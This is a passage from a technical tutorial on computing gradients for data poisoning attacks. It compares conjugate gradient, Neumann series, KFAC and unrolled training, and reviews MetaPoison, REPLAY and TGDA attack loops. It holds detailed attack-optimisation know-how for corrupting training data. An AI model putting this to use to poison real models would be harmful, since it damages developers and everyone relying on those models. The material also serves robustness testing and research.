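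### Flat directions and minibatch noise

If the second curvature in the example is exactly zero, the Hessian is singular (it has no inverse), and pᵀAp = 0 in the second iteration of CG. Rahimi notes that the Hessian of a deep network is singular in general. A linear regression with 500 weights and 100 training examples shows one reason, since its weights can move in at least 400 independent directions without changing any training prediction.

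The damped inverse multiplies any component of b in a flat direction by 1/λ, or 1,000 when λ = 0.001. Reducing λ towards zero therefore doesn't make the total gradient converge to a correct value unless b has no component in the flat directions.

Computing the Hessian on a minibatch adds more flat directions, because fewer examples constrain the weights. It also adds noise, which biases the inverse. If the true curvature is 0.1 but half the batches give 0.05 and half give 0.15, the average of the inverses is 13.3 instead of 10. Averaging many total gradients from small batches would not remove this bias.

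CG also requires the matrix A to stay the same throughout a solve. Drawing a new batch for each iteration changes A, so the search directions no longer satisfy pᵢᵀApⱼ = 0. The program should use one fixed batch per solve, as large as time allows. Random layers, such as dropout, must also behave identically at every iteration.

For anyone testing the robustness of their own model, a faulty solver produces a weak attack, which is easy to mistake for a robust model. Several cheap records help to tell them apart:

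- The relative residual at the end of each solve, computed from a fresh product b − Av, because the running value of r drifts with rounding.
- The sign of pᵀAp at each iteration, together with pᵀAp/pᵀp, which is the curvature along p. In the two examples this ratio is 0.101 and −0.099 at the second iteration, very close to the small eigenvalue.
- The number of iterations, and whether the solver stopped at the tolerance or at the limit.
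- The angle between total gradients computed with the chosen damping and with ten times more and ten times less. A large angle means that the damping is deciding which way the poisoned points move.

### Neumann series, the identity and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The truncated Neumann series is an alternative to CG that also uses one Hessian-vector product per term. It extends the formula for a geometric series to matrices:

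$$
A^{-1} b \;\approx\; \eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (I - \eta A)^k\, b .
$$

As K grows, the sum converges to the exact answer if every eigenvalue of A lies between 0 and 2/η. The terms are closely related to the steps of gradient descent with step size η, so truncating the series resembles unrolling a limited number of training steps.

The series converges slowly when curvatures differ. In the two-weight example, η must be below 0.2 because of the steep direction. With η = 0.1, the first term solves the steep direction exactly, but each further term reduces the error in the flat direction by only 1%. Fifty terms give a total gradient of 4.05, and bringing the flat component within 1% of its true value takes 459 terms, whereas CG needs two iterations. With negative curvature the terms grow, and the method has no equivalent of pᵀAp for detecting this. The advantage of the series is that it can use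 a fresh batch for each term, and *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* uses this stochastic version for its large models.

Replacing the Hessian with the identity removes the solve, since v then equals b. The total gradient in the example becomes 2. With two poisoned coordinates, it points in the direction (1, 1), the same as after one CG iteration from zero, because the first CG step is always a multiple of b. The method treats all directions as equally curved, so it ignores that the weights move most in flat directions.

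The Gauss-Newton matrix deals with negative curvature by leaving out the part of the Hessian that can cause it. The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two terms:

$$
\nabla_{ww} f = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n J_n^\top C_n J_n}_{\text{Gauss-Newton}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_i g_{n,i}\, \nabla_{ww} z_{n,i}}_{\text{remainder}} .
$$

For training example n, zₙ contains the network's outputs, Jₙ contains their derivatives with respect to the weights, and gₙ and Cₙ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, so Cₙ has no negative eigenvalues, and neither does the first term. According to *Small steps and giant leaps* (2018), multiplying this matrix by a vector takes about as much computation as two backward passes.

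The matrix can still be singular. With ten classes, each example adds at most nine independent curved directions, so a batch of 1,000 images gives at most 9,000. In a model with a million weights, at least 991,000 directions remain flat, so the solver still needs damping.

The remainder is small when the model fits its training data, because gₙ is then close to zero. However, the model may fit poisoned points poorly, since they can conflict with the clean data. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) also cautions that even if the Gauss-Newton matrix is preferable for optimisation, the remainder may still matter for influence functions, which use the same inverse Hessian as the total gradient.

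### KFAC and its cheap inverse

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) goes further by replacing the Gauss-Newton matrix with one that can be inverted directly. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, by Liao, Dangel and Yu, proposes using KFAC instead of CG in nested problems, including in TGDA.

Consider a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W with d₁ rows and d₂ columns. The layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is an average over training examples of Bₙ ⊗ aₙaₙᵀ, where Bₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The Kronecker product B ⊗ A is a large matrix made of copies of A, each multiplied by one entry of B. KFAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

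$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_n B_n \otimes a_n a_n^\top \;\approx\; B \otimes A,
\qquad B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n B_n, \quad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n a_n a_n^\top .
$$

The replacement is exact if the sizes of the inputs and of the output curvatures are unrelated across examples. If they are related, it can be inexact. For a layer with one weight and two examples, with squared inputs of 1 and 3 and output curvatures of 3 and 1, the average of the products is 3, but the product of the averages is 4.

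The inverse of B ⊗ A is B⁻¹ ⊗ A⁻¹. To apply it, the program reshapes the layer's part of b into a matrix V of the same shape as W and computes B⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs, the full block has 78,400 rows and columns and uses about 25 GB of memory. The two factors together use 2.5 MB, and inverting them takes about a million times fewer operations than inverting the block.

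KFAC assumes that weights in different layers do not interact, and for convolutional layers it also makes assumptions about how derivatives vary across the image (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025). According to *Better Hessians Matter*, in networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits can be nonzero only between layers. KFAC already discards interactions between layers, so the Gauss-Newton step loses nothing more for these networks.

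Damping also works differently in KFAC. Liao and colleagues add a multiple of the identity to each factor, π√λ for A and √λ/π for B, where π balances the sizes of the two. Multiplying out the product gives

$$
\Big(B + \tfrac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\pi} I\Big) \otimes \Big(A + \pi\sqrt{\lambda}\, I\Big)
= B \otimes A + \lambda I + \pi\sqrt{\lambda}\, (B \otimes I) + \tfrac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\pi}\, (I \otimes A).
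$$

The last two terms make this damping stronger than adding λ alone. For example, if both factors have an eigenvalue of 0.1 and π is 1, the curvature of their product is 0.01. With λ = 0.001, ordinary damping raises it to 0.011, and factored damping raises it to 0.017. A λ tuned for CG is therefore not directly comparable with the same λ in KFAC.

The factor B requires an estimate of the output curvature. The standard method samples a label from the model's predictions for each example and runs an extra backward pass. An "empirical" variant uses the true labels and reuses the backward pass already computed for training. Liao and colleagues use the empirical variant for their poisoning experiments.

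Like KFAC, Rahimi's algorithm is a direct method, but it solves the damped system with the true Hessian. Its running time is proportional to the number of layers and grows with the cube of the largest layer's number of weights or activations, whichever is greater. For the layer with 78,400 weights, that is on the order of 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. The method suits very deep and narrow networks, but Rahimi acknowledges that most modern networks are short and wide.

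### Measured accuracy and running time

Liao and colleagues compared the solvers on a linear regression with random data, where they could compute the exact inverse. They used 100 training examples, damping of 0.00001 and an increasing number of weights. The table shows the relative error of each approximate inverse after that inverse is scaled by the best-fitting constant.

| Method | 10 weights | 100 weights | 500 weights |
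|---|---|---|---|
| KFAC | 0.0076 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
| CG, 3 iterations | 0.0011 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| CG, 10 iterations | 0.00063 | 0.00087 | 0.078 |
| Neumann, 3 terms | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Neumann, 50 terms | 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.14 |
| Identity | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

KFAC is less accurate than 10 iterations of CG at 100 weights, but at 500 weights its error is about a tenth of CG's. The iterative methods become less accurate because the condition number rises while the number of iterations or terms stays fixed. The three-term Neumann series ends up less accurate than the identity approximation.

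The test favours KFAC because its Kronecker factorisation is exact for linear regression. The model has one layer and one output, and the output curvature is the same for every example, so the average of the products equals the product of the averages. The result shows how fixed budgets hurt CG and Neumann series, but not how well KFAC approximates the Hessian of a deep network.

The error measure also gives most weight to the flattest directions. With 500 weights and 100 examples, the damped inverse is 100,000 in at least 400 directions. A method that failed completely in a direction with curvature 1 would add only about 0.00001 to its relative error. The figures for 500 weights therefore mostly measure how well each method reproduces the effect of the damping.

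Their other comparisons use real networks but measure the final result instead of the error in solving the linear system. In data hypercleaning, many training labels are wrong, and the outer problem is to weight each training example so that the trained model does well on clean validation data. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, KFAC reached a lower test loss than CG at every batch size from 256 to 5,000, although neither method improved steadily with larger batches. On a linear model, both did poorly with small batches, and the gap between them closed as batches grew. This fits the expectation that noise in the Hessian hurts CG, though a difference in final loss could also come from other parts of the optimisation.

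KFAC can save more time by reusing its factors over several iterations. On ResNet-18, updating them every ten iterations instead of every iteration cut the time per iteration from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds, but the best test loss rose from 1.24 to 1.35. EKFAC, which corrects the eigenvalues of KFAC's approximation, reached a best test loss of 1.21 but took 1.83 seconds per iteration with updates every iteration.

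The largest test applied data hypercleaning to BERT, which has 110 million weights. Liao and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card to train either the last layer alone or all 12 layers. The table gives test accuracy and total time on TREC, a dataset of questions labeled by type. The identity method is SAMA, an existing algorithm for large nested problems.

| Solver | Last layer only | All 12 layers |
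|---|---|---|
| KFAC | 77.6%, 773 s | 63.7%, 1,988 s |
| CG, 3 iterations | 75.6%, 964 s | 62.8%, 4,610 s |
| Neumann, 3 terms | 53.5%, 1,209 s | 61.4%, 3,823 s |
| Neumann, 10 terms | 70.7%, 1,682 s | 61.5%, 8,729 s |
| Identity (SAMA) | 62.9%, 603 s | 59.8%, 1,039 s |

When all 12 layers were trained, KFAC took less than half as long as CG, even though CG ran for only three iterations. Using the identity took about half as long as KFAC. The evidence that KFAC is more accurate than CG is weaker. With all 12 layers, its lead was 2.5 points on YouTube, 0.9 on TREC and 0.4 on SemEval, the three datasets tested. The TREC lead is smaller than the reported spread of either method over five runs. The main text gives the length of these runs as 1,000 iterations and the appendix gives it as 2,000, so the total times can be used to compare solvers but don't give a reliable time per iteration.

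## Differentiating through training steps

Unrolling treats training as K fixed arithmetic steps from fixed starting weights and differentiates the final weights with respect to the poisoned points x. Implicit differentiation needs a linear solve because it computes how a minimum of the training loss moves as x changes. Unrolling doesn't need this solve, and it doesn't require the final weights to be at a minimum or the Hessian to be invertible.

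### The derivative of a training run

Gradient descent with step size η computes

$$
w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w f(x, w_t), \qquad t = 0, \dots, K-1 .
$$

The starting weights w₀ don't depend on x. Every later set of weights does, both because x appears in the gradient and because the step begins from weights that x has already influenced. Let Zₜ stand for dwₜ/dx, Hₜ for the Hessian and Mₜ for the mixed derivative ∇_wx f, both at wₜ. Differentiating the update gives

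$$
Z_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, Z_t - \eta M_t, \qquad Z_0 = 0 .
$$

A program could run this recursion alongside training and multiply the last Z by the validation gradient. This forward order doesn't require storing earlier weights, and it gives a usable gradient after every step. But Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* that its running time is proportional to the number of outer variables. That is fast enough for a learning rate and a momentum coefficient, but too slow for 784,000 poisoned pixels.

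The backward order starts from the validation loss and carries a single vector u with one entry per weight:

```
run K training steps from w_0, keeping w_0, ..., w_K
u ← gradient of the validation loss at w_K
g ← 0
for t = K−1 down to 0:
    g ← g − η · (∇_xw f at w_t) u
    u ← u − η · (Hessian at w_t) u
return g
```

Before the loop processes step t, u holds the derivative of the final validation loss with respect to the weights after that step. The first line of the loop adds the effect of x's direct use in the step, and the second line turns u into the derivative with respect to the weights before the step. Domke (2012) proved in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling* that this procedure returns the exact derivative of the K-step run.

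Neither product needs a stored matrix, so the backward pass does about as much work per step as CG does per iteration. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) puts this work at two to three times the operations of an ordinary backward pass. Total time grows in proportion to K, regardless of the number of poisoned pixels. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020) uses reverse-mode differentiation, the backward order, for this reason. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same nested problem.

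### Storing or recomputing the path

The loop needs the weights in reverse order, so the simplest program keeps a copy of them from every step. For a model with a million weights, the copies take up 400 MB after 100 steps and 40 GB after 10,000. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) considers weights that fill 1 GB and receive tens of thousands of updates, so storing every copy would take tens of terabytes.

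Saving only some copies of the weights and recomputing the others reduces memory use. If the program saves every tenth set of weights in a 100-step run, it can rerun each ten-step segment when the backward pass reaches it. It then holds roughly 20 copies at once and does about as much extra computation as one training run.

REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, applies this idea recursively. It splits training into k segments, saves a copy of the training state at the start of each, and splits a segment again when it needs the weights inside. For K training steps, storage grows as k log_k(K), and the computation is equivalent to 1 + log_k(K) training runs. With 4,096 steps and k = 16, REPLAY needs on the order of 48 copies instead of 4,096, and the work of four runs. The reruns must reproduce the original run exactly, including the batch order and any random changes to the images.

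### Running training in reverse

The back-gradient method stores no path at all, because it runs the training steps in reverse. Maclaurin and colleagues showed how to do this for gradient descent with momentum, where a velocity v accumulates past gradients and moves the weights:

$$
v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\nabla_w f(x, w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha v_{t+1} .
$$

The program subtracts α times the later velocity, vₜ₊₁, from the later weights to get wₜ, computes the training gradient there, and solves the first equation for vₜ. Repeating this with exact arithmetic would recover the starting weights.

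Maclaurin and colleagues report that the procedure "fails utterly" with rounding. Each reverse step divides by γ to solve for vₜ, and because γ is below 1, this magnifies the rounding errors. At γ = 0.9, they grow by a factor of about 38,000 over 100 steps and 1.4 billion over 200. More careful rounding can only postpone the problem, because training takes many different starting points towards the same minimum, and the weights hold less and less information about where they began.

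They represent weights and velocities as integers and use a buffer to save the remainder that each multiplication by γ would otherwise discard. At γ = 0.9, the buffer needs about 0.15 bits per velocity entry per step, roughly 200 times less than storing a new 32-bit number.

Plain gradient descent is harder to reverse, because it has no velocity from which to recover wₜ. Reversing a step means solving wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇_w f(x, wₜ) for wₜ, which also appears inside the gradient. The equation has at most one solution if η times the largest curvature is below 1, but finding it takes an iterative solve at every step. Engstrom and colleagues classify plain stochastic gradient descent as non-reversible.

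Muñoz-González and colleagues, by contrast, list gradient descent with a fixed step size among the procedures that a program can trace backwards. Their printed algorithm does so by using the gradient at the later weights:

$$
w_t \approx w_{t+1} + \eta\, \nabla_w f(x, w_{t+1}) .
$$

It also evaluates each step's Hessian and mixed derivative at those later weights. Muñoz-González and colleagues credit both Domke and Maclaurin with the idea of reversing the steps, but Domke uses the actual path and suggests checkpoints when storage is limited.

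The approximation is accurate in flat directions but poor in steep ones. In a direction with curvature h, a training step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, and the approximate reverse step multiplies it by 1 + ηh. In the two-weight example, with curvatures 10 and 0.1 and η = 0.05, 60 steps forwards and 60 back leave the flat weight at more than 99.8% of its original distance from the minimum. The steep weight ends up practically at the minimum, because each pair of one forward and one reverse step reduces its distance by a quarter.

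Each forward step halves the steep weight's distance, and an exact reversal would double it again. But a 32-bit floating-point number carries only 24 binary digits, so after about 24 forward steps the reversal has only rounding error to double.

These errors don't affect the gradient in the two-weight example, because its Hessian and mixed derivative are the same at all weights. In a network, both change along the training path, so the printed method only approximates the unrolled gradient. The approximation gets worse with larger steps and faster-changing curvature.

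### The 2017 experiments

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the method mainly on small models. For spam detection (54 features) and ransomware detection (400 features), they attacked logistic regression, a linear classifier called Adaline, and a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. They used 100 training examples and 400 validation examples for each model and averaged the results over ten random splits. They truncated training to 100 steps for logistic regression, 80 for Adaline, and 200 for the network.

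On the spam data, the linear classifiers' error rose to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, and the network's rose to 25%. On the ransomware data, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models. Points optimised against one linear model did similar damage to the other and less to the network. Points optimised against the network did much less damage to the linear models.

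One experiment tested the attack on a ten-class logistic regression classifier for handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images and 60 steps. Adding 60 poisoned points almost doubled the test error, raising it far more than adding 60 randomly mislabelled images did.

The attack on a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights raised error slightly but not significantly across five splits. The network was trained on 1,000 images to tell apart the digits 1, 5 and 6, and the attack optimised ten poisoned points one at a time, in two passes. The same attack on logistic regression raised error from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random label flips.

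Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, but say this needs fuller evaluation. Their experiment can't distinguish a robust network from a weak attack. The result could also be due to using only ten poisoning points (1% of the training set), inaccurate gradients, or optimising each point separately.

### Truncation bias

Computation time grows with K, and so does memory unless the program recomputes the path, which is a strong reason to unroll only a few steps. But the gradient from a short unroll omits most of the response in flat directions. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, the unrolled gradient is 0.1 + 10(1 − 0.99ᴷ), the same value that K terms of the Neumann series give.

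| Unrolled steps K | Unrolled gradient | Share of the true 10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.92 | 19% |
| 100 | 6.44 | 64% |
| 458 | 10.0 | 99% |

The first row is η times the result of replacing the Hessian with the identity. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* describes this replacement as effectively one-step unrolling.

The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number, whereas the standard bound for CG grows with its square root.

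The unrolled gradient's direction becomes accurate sooner than its length. In the version of the example with two poisoned coordinates, the true gradient is (0.1, 10). Two unrolled steps give (0.1, 0.199), which is about 26 degrees off, and 20 steps give (0.1, 1.82), which is less than 3 degrees off.

Truncation resembles damping because, in a nearly flat direction, K steps multiply the validation gradient by about Kη, and damping of λ multiplies it by about 1/λ. Twenty steps with η = 0.1 should therefore behave like damping of 0.5, which gives a total gradient of 1.76 in the example, close to the 1.92 obtained by unrolling.

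Negative curvature causes less trouble for unrolling than for the implicit formula. In the saddle example, where the implicit formula gives −9.9, unrolling 20 steps gives 2.30, the exact derivative with respect to x of the loss after those steps. But this derivative grows exponentially with the number of steps and reaches 17.1 after 100.

A biased gradient may still be good enough for optimisation. In *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) train for many steps but backpropagate through only the last few. In hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning tasks, this often performed about as well as using the exact gradient, with far less memory and half the computation.

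### The limit of many steps

Unrolling and implicit differentiation agree if unrolling starts at a minimum and continues for long enough. At a minimum w* the training gradient is zero, so every step leaves the weights where they are, and H and M stay constant. The recursion for Z then adds up to

$$
Z_K = -\,\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (I - \eta H)^k M .
$$

This is a truncated Neumann series. To find its sum, multiply the powers by ηH, which equals I − (I − ηH). All the intermediate terms cancel:

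$$
\eta H \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (I - \eta H)^k = I - (I - \eta H)^K .
$$

If H has an inverse, it follows that

$$
Z_K = -\,\big[\, I - (I - \eta H)^K \,\big]\, H^{-1} M .
$$

If every eigenvalue of H lies between 0 and 2/η, the usual condition for a Neumann series, each training step is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks any small displacement from the minimum. The remaining power (I − ηH)ᴷ then vanishes as K grows, leaving −H⁻¹M, the implicit formula for dw*/dx. This power also gives the exact truncation error, and it produces the factor 0.99ᴷ in the two-weight example.

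Lorraine and colleagues proved the result for stochastic gradient descent. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) reviews their proof and notes that neither loss has to be quadratic. The argument also extends to other training algorithms. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) writes a general step as subtracting an update u from the weights, and the condition becomes ‖I − ∂u/∂w‖ < 1. For gradient descent, u is η∇_w f, which gives the same series.

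### When training stops early

Real training often stops before reaching a minimum, and the two methods then give different results. In the two-weight example, suppose the validation loss is ½w₂² and x = 1. After 20 steps from zero with η = 0.1, w₂ is 1.82, while its value at the minimum is 10.

The implicit formula multiplies the slope of the validation loss at the current weight, 1.82, by the response of a fully trained weight, 10, which gives 18.2. Unrolling multiplies the same slope by the response of the 20-step run, 1.82, which gives 3.3. After complete training, both factors would be 10, so the converged answer is 100.

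| Training steps | w₂ | Implicit formula | Unrolling the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.82 | 18.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 6.34 | 63.4 | 40.2 |
| 460 | 9.90 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Converged | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The unrolled values are exact for the runs that produced them. If the model under test trains for 20 steps from zero, its validation loss rises at a rate of 3.3. The implicit values are exact only in the last row. In earlier rows, they combine the validation slope of a partly trained model with the response of a fully trained one. They are closer than the unrolled values to the converged answer in this example because only the slope differs from its converged value.

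The choice of method therefore depends on how the model under test will be trained. Unrolling suits a short fine-tuning run with known starting weights and batch order. The implicit formula suits training that gets close to a minimum, especially when there are too many steps to unroll. A long run that stops well short of a minimum is hard to handle with either method, because the implicit formula is inaccurate there and a short unrolled segment covers only part of the run.

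The run must also have a fixed number of steps. Domke warns against differentiating a run that stops once it reaches a tolerance. A small change in the inputs can add or remove a step, and the final result may then have no derivative.

Domke also tested how precisely the implicit method must solve its inner problem, using an image-denoising model and tolerances from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸. The loosest tolerance that did not produce bad search directions and poor solutions was 10⁻⁴. Unrolling 15 steps of gradient descent with momentum gave similar denoising results with far fewer gradient evaluations. The comparison suits unrolling because the unrolled model also stops after 15 steps when it is used.

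More steps don't always bring the unrolled derivative closer to the converged one. If the training loss is ½xw², x sets the curvature, and the minimum is at w = 0 for every positive x, so the converged derivative is zero. When training starts from w = 1 with η = 0.1 and x = 0.1, the unrolled derivative after t steps is −0.1t(0.99)ᵗ⁻¹. It reaches −3.7 at step 100, even though w moves steadily towards the minimum, and doesn't return to within 0.1 of zero until about step 645.

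*The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) analyses this behaviour for quadratic losses. It finds that large training steps can cause a long initial phase in which the derivative gets worse, while small steps avoid that phase but converge slowly. The effect can arise in poisoning because moving a poisoned point changes the curvature of the training loss as well as its slope.

Differentiating through only the later steps reduces the error. In the example, each of the 100 steps contributes equally to the error, so using only the last 20 reduces it from 3.7 to 0.74. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) shows that dropping early iterations reduces the problem and saves memory. It also reports that warm-starting, which continues from the previous weights after each outer update, has a similar effect because it leaves out the earlier history.

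### MetaPoison: two steps from many starting points

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) unrolls only two training steps, but does so from many points in training. The attack makes small changes to training images, leaving their labels correct, so that a network trained from scratch will misclassify one chosen test image.

The attack maintains 24 models at different stages, from barely trained to trained for many epochs (passes through the training set). For each update of the poisoned images, it does the following:

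1. It copies each model's weights, takes two training steps on the poisoned data, and measures the loss on the target image with the attacker's label.
2. It averages this loss over the 24 models, differentiates it back through the two steps, and updates the poisoned images.
3. It trains each original model normally for one more epoch, and restarts any model that has reached the last epoch from new random weights.

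The gradient therefore measures how the images affect the target two steps later, averaged over many points in training. It does not estimate how the fully trained model responds, so the attack relies on many small effects in the same direction adding up over a complete run.

Huang and colleagues justify unrolling so few steps by noting that rounding errors accumulate over a long backward pass, and that an exact gradient for one training run can overfit that run's starting weights and batch order. They also cite the exponential error bound of Shaban and colleagues to argue that the first few steps capture most of the gradient. This argument is weaker, since two steps capture only 3% of the gradient in the two-weight example.

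Their experiments support small K more directly. One step produced worse poisoned images, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and 12 did slightly better. The variety of models mattered more. Images optimised against a single model were ineffective, and success levelled off at around 24 models. Restarting the models with new random weights raised the success rate from 51% to 60%.

By the paper's count, the method takes 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned image (2 training steps × 2 for differentiating through them × 60 updates × 24 models). Making 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, took about six GPU-hours.

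When Huang and colleagues adapted the attack to lower overall accuracy, it added only a few percentage points of error. They suggest that a loss over many images constrains the poisoned points more than a loss over one. The limit on visible changes to each image also applied here, so the result does not isolate how well two-step unrolling works for indiscriminate attacks.

### Exact gradients that are hard to use

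REPLAY can differentiate through a whole training run, which removes truncation bias. But when Engstrom and colleagues applied it to standard training routines, the gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They attribute this to the outer problem, in which the loss after training can be such a jagged function of the training data that its slope at one point poorly predicts the loss a short distance away.

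They measure the jaggedness with three training runs, shifting the training data by the same small amount between runs. For each weight, they check whether the two shifts changed it in the same direction, and they give more influence to weights that moved further. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means that a gradient step is more likely to have the predicted effect.

Widening the network, placing batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations) before the nonlinearity, and scaling down the final outputs raise the score with little loss of accuracy. An attacker can't impose these changes on someone else's model, but can optimise poisoned data against a smooth version and test it on an ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues altered 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images in this way. Accuracy fell by 14 points on the smooth version and 10 on a standard one.

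## Running the attack loop and testing its output

TGDA switches back and forth between the outer and inner problems. With the model's weights w fixed, it moves the poisoned points x along the total gradient. With x fixed, it trains the model on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Lu and colleagues add a second neural network, the generator, which produces the poisoned points. The attack adjusts the generator's parameters θ instead of adjusting pixels directly:

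```
input: clean training data, validation data, generator G with parameters θ,
       model weights w, step sizes α and β, step counts m and n
pretrain G to reproduce its input images; pretrain w on the clean training data
repeat:
    repeat m times:                      # attacker
        solve (Hessian of f) v = ∇_w ℓ
        θ ← θ − α · ∇_θ( ∇_w f(G(θ), w) · v )      # v held constant
    repeat n times:                      # model
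        w ← w − β · ∇_w f(G(θ), w)
retrain a new model from scratch on the clean data plus G(θ); measure test accuracy
```

The attacker's update has a minus sign to cancel the one in the total gradient, so the step increases the validation loss. The defaults are m = 1, n = 20, α = 0.01 and β = 0.1. On MNIST the loop runs for 200 epochs in batches of 1,000 images.

According to Lu and colleagues, earlier attacks usually took one descent step per update. They prefer 20 steps because developers normally train a model to convergence before deploying it. But where the curvature is 0.1, 20 steps with β = 0.1 cover 18% of the distance to the minimum, so the loop depends on progress carried over from earlier rounds.

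### What the convergence theory covers

Evtushenko proposed and analysed these updates in two 1974 papers, for games in which both players share one loss. According to Zhang and colleagues, Evtushenko proved in the second paper, *Iterative Methods for Solving Minimax Problems*, that updates started close enough to a solution converge linearly, meaning that the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. Evtushenko did not work out how close the start must be or what the factor is, and used the same step size for both players. In *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020) extended the analysis to noisy gradients, to players with different losses, and to a leader that moves more slowly than the follower.

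Zhang and colleagues then derived the exact factor for the shared-loss game. Their theorem applies near a strict local minimax point. In the terms of a poisoning attack, both gradients are zero there, the training loss curves upwards in every direction of w, and the attacker's objective curves downwards in every direction of x once the model's response is included. Near such a point, the error shrinks per step by

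$$
\rho = \max(\rho_L, \rho_F), \qquad
\rho_L = \max_i |1 - \alpha \lambda_i|, \quad
\rho_F = \max_j |1 - \beta \mu_j| ,
$$

where μ are the curvatures of the training loss, and λ are the curvatures of the attacker's objective with the sign reversed. The slower player sets the pace. If the model's condition number is 100, even the best β gives ρ_F = 0.98, and reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 345 steps.

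This factor doesn't carry over to the usual poisoning problem, where the two losses differ. With a shared loss, a small error in the weights has no first-order effect on the total gradient near the solution, so the two players' errors barely interact. With separate losses, the error does have a first-order effect. In the averaging model, for example, a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5 reduced the total gradient from 0.05 to 0.03.

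An example with one weight shows the consequence. Let f = ½(w − x)² and ℓ = −½(w − 1)². Training gives w* = x, the best attack is x = 1, and the total gradient is 1 − w. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.1, the shared-loss formula would give a factor of 0.9. If both players update simultaneously from the same current values, the error grows by about 2.5% per step and x and w spiral outwards. If the model steps second and uses the new x, the error shrinks by about 5% per step. The equations in the main text of Lu and colleagues use simultaneous updates, but their algorithm alternates them, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the algorithm.

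The conditions of the theory also fail in several ways for a real attack:

- A network's Hessian has flat and often negative directions, so the training loss doesn't curve upwards everywhere.
- Many settings of θ can produce the same images, so the attacker's objective is flat in some directions of θ.
- Pixel intensities have limits. If the best attack lies at a limit, the total gradient there need not be zero.

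Even where the theory holds, it guarantees only a local solution, which may do little damage.

### Follow-the-ridge and gradient descent-Newton

Two related algorithms use the same derivatives but change how the model follows the attacker. *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (2019) introduced follow-the-ridge, also for games with a shared loss. The ridge is the set of points where the follower has already made its best response. Suppose the pair is on the ridge. The follower's gradient is then zero, so in plain gradient descent-ascent only the leader moves, and the pair leaves the ridge. Follow-the-ridge adds the follower's predicted response to the leader's step. For a poisoning attack, the model's update becomes

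$$
w \leftarrow w - \beta \nabla_w f \;-\; \alpha\, (\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1}\, \nabla_{wx} f \; D_x \ell .
$$

The last term is dw*/dx times the attacker's step. In the averaging model, it raises the weight by 0.1 when x rises by 1, as retraining would. Lu and colleagues print this term with a plus sign in their appendix, which would lower the weight by 0.1. The plus sign is wrong here because the leader ascends, though it is correct in the papers on minimax problems, where the leader descends.

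*On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* proves that, with a suitable learning rate, every strictly stable fixed point of follow-the-ridge is a local minimax point, and every local minimax point is a stable fixed point. Zhang and colleagues show that follow-the-ridge and TGDA have the same convergence factor near a solution, because the matrices by which they multiply the ordinary gradients are transposes of each other.

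Zhang and colleagues propose gradient descent-Newton, which replaces the model's gradient step with a Newton step, w − (∇_ww f)⁻¹∇_w f. This removes ρ_F from the convergence factor. They also prove a version of this result for players with different losses, so this variant's theory fits poisoning best.

One comparison of the methods used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images of the digits 0 and 1 and another tries to tell them from real ones. TGDA took 6.1 seconds per epoch, follow-the-ridge 6.2 and gradient descent-Newton 4.5, with at most 16 conjugate gradient iterations per solve. Gradient descent-Newton converged much faster than the other two, which made slow progress or none.

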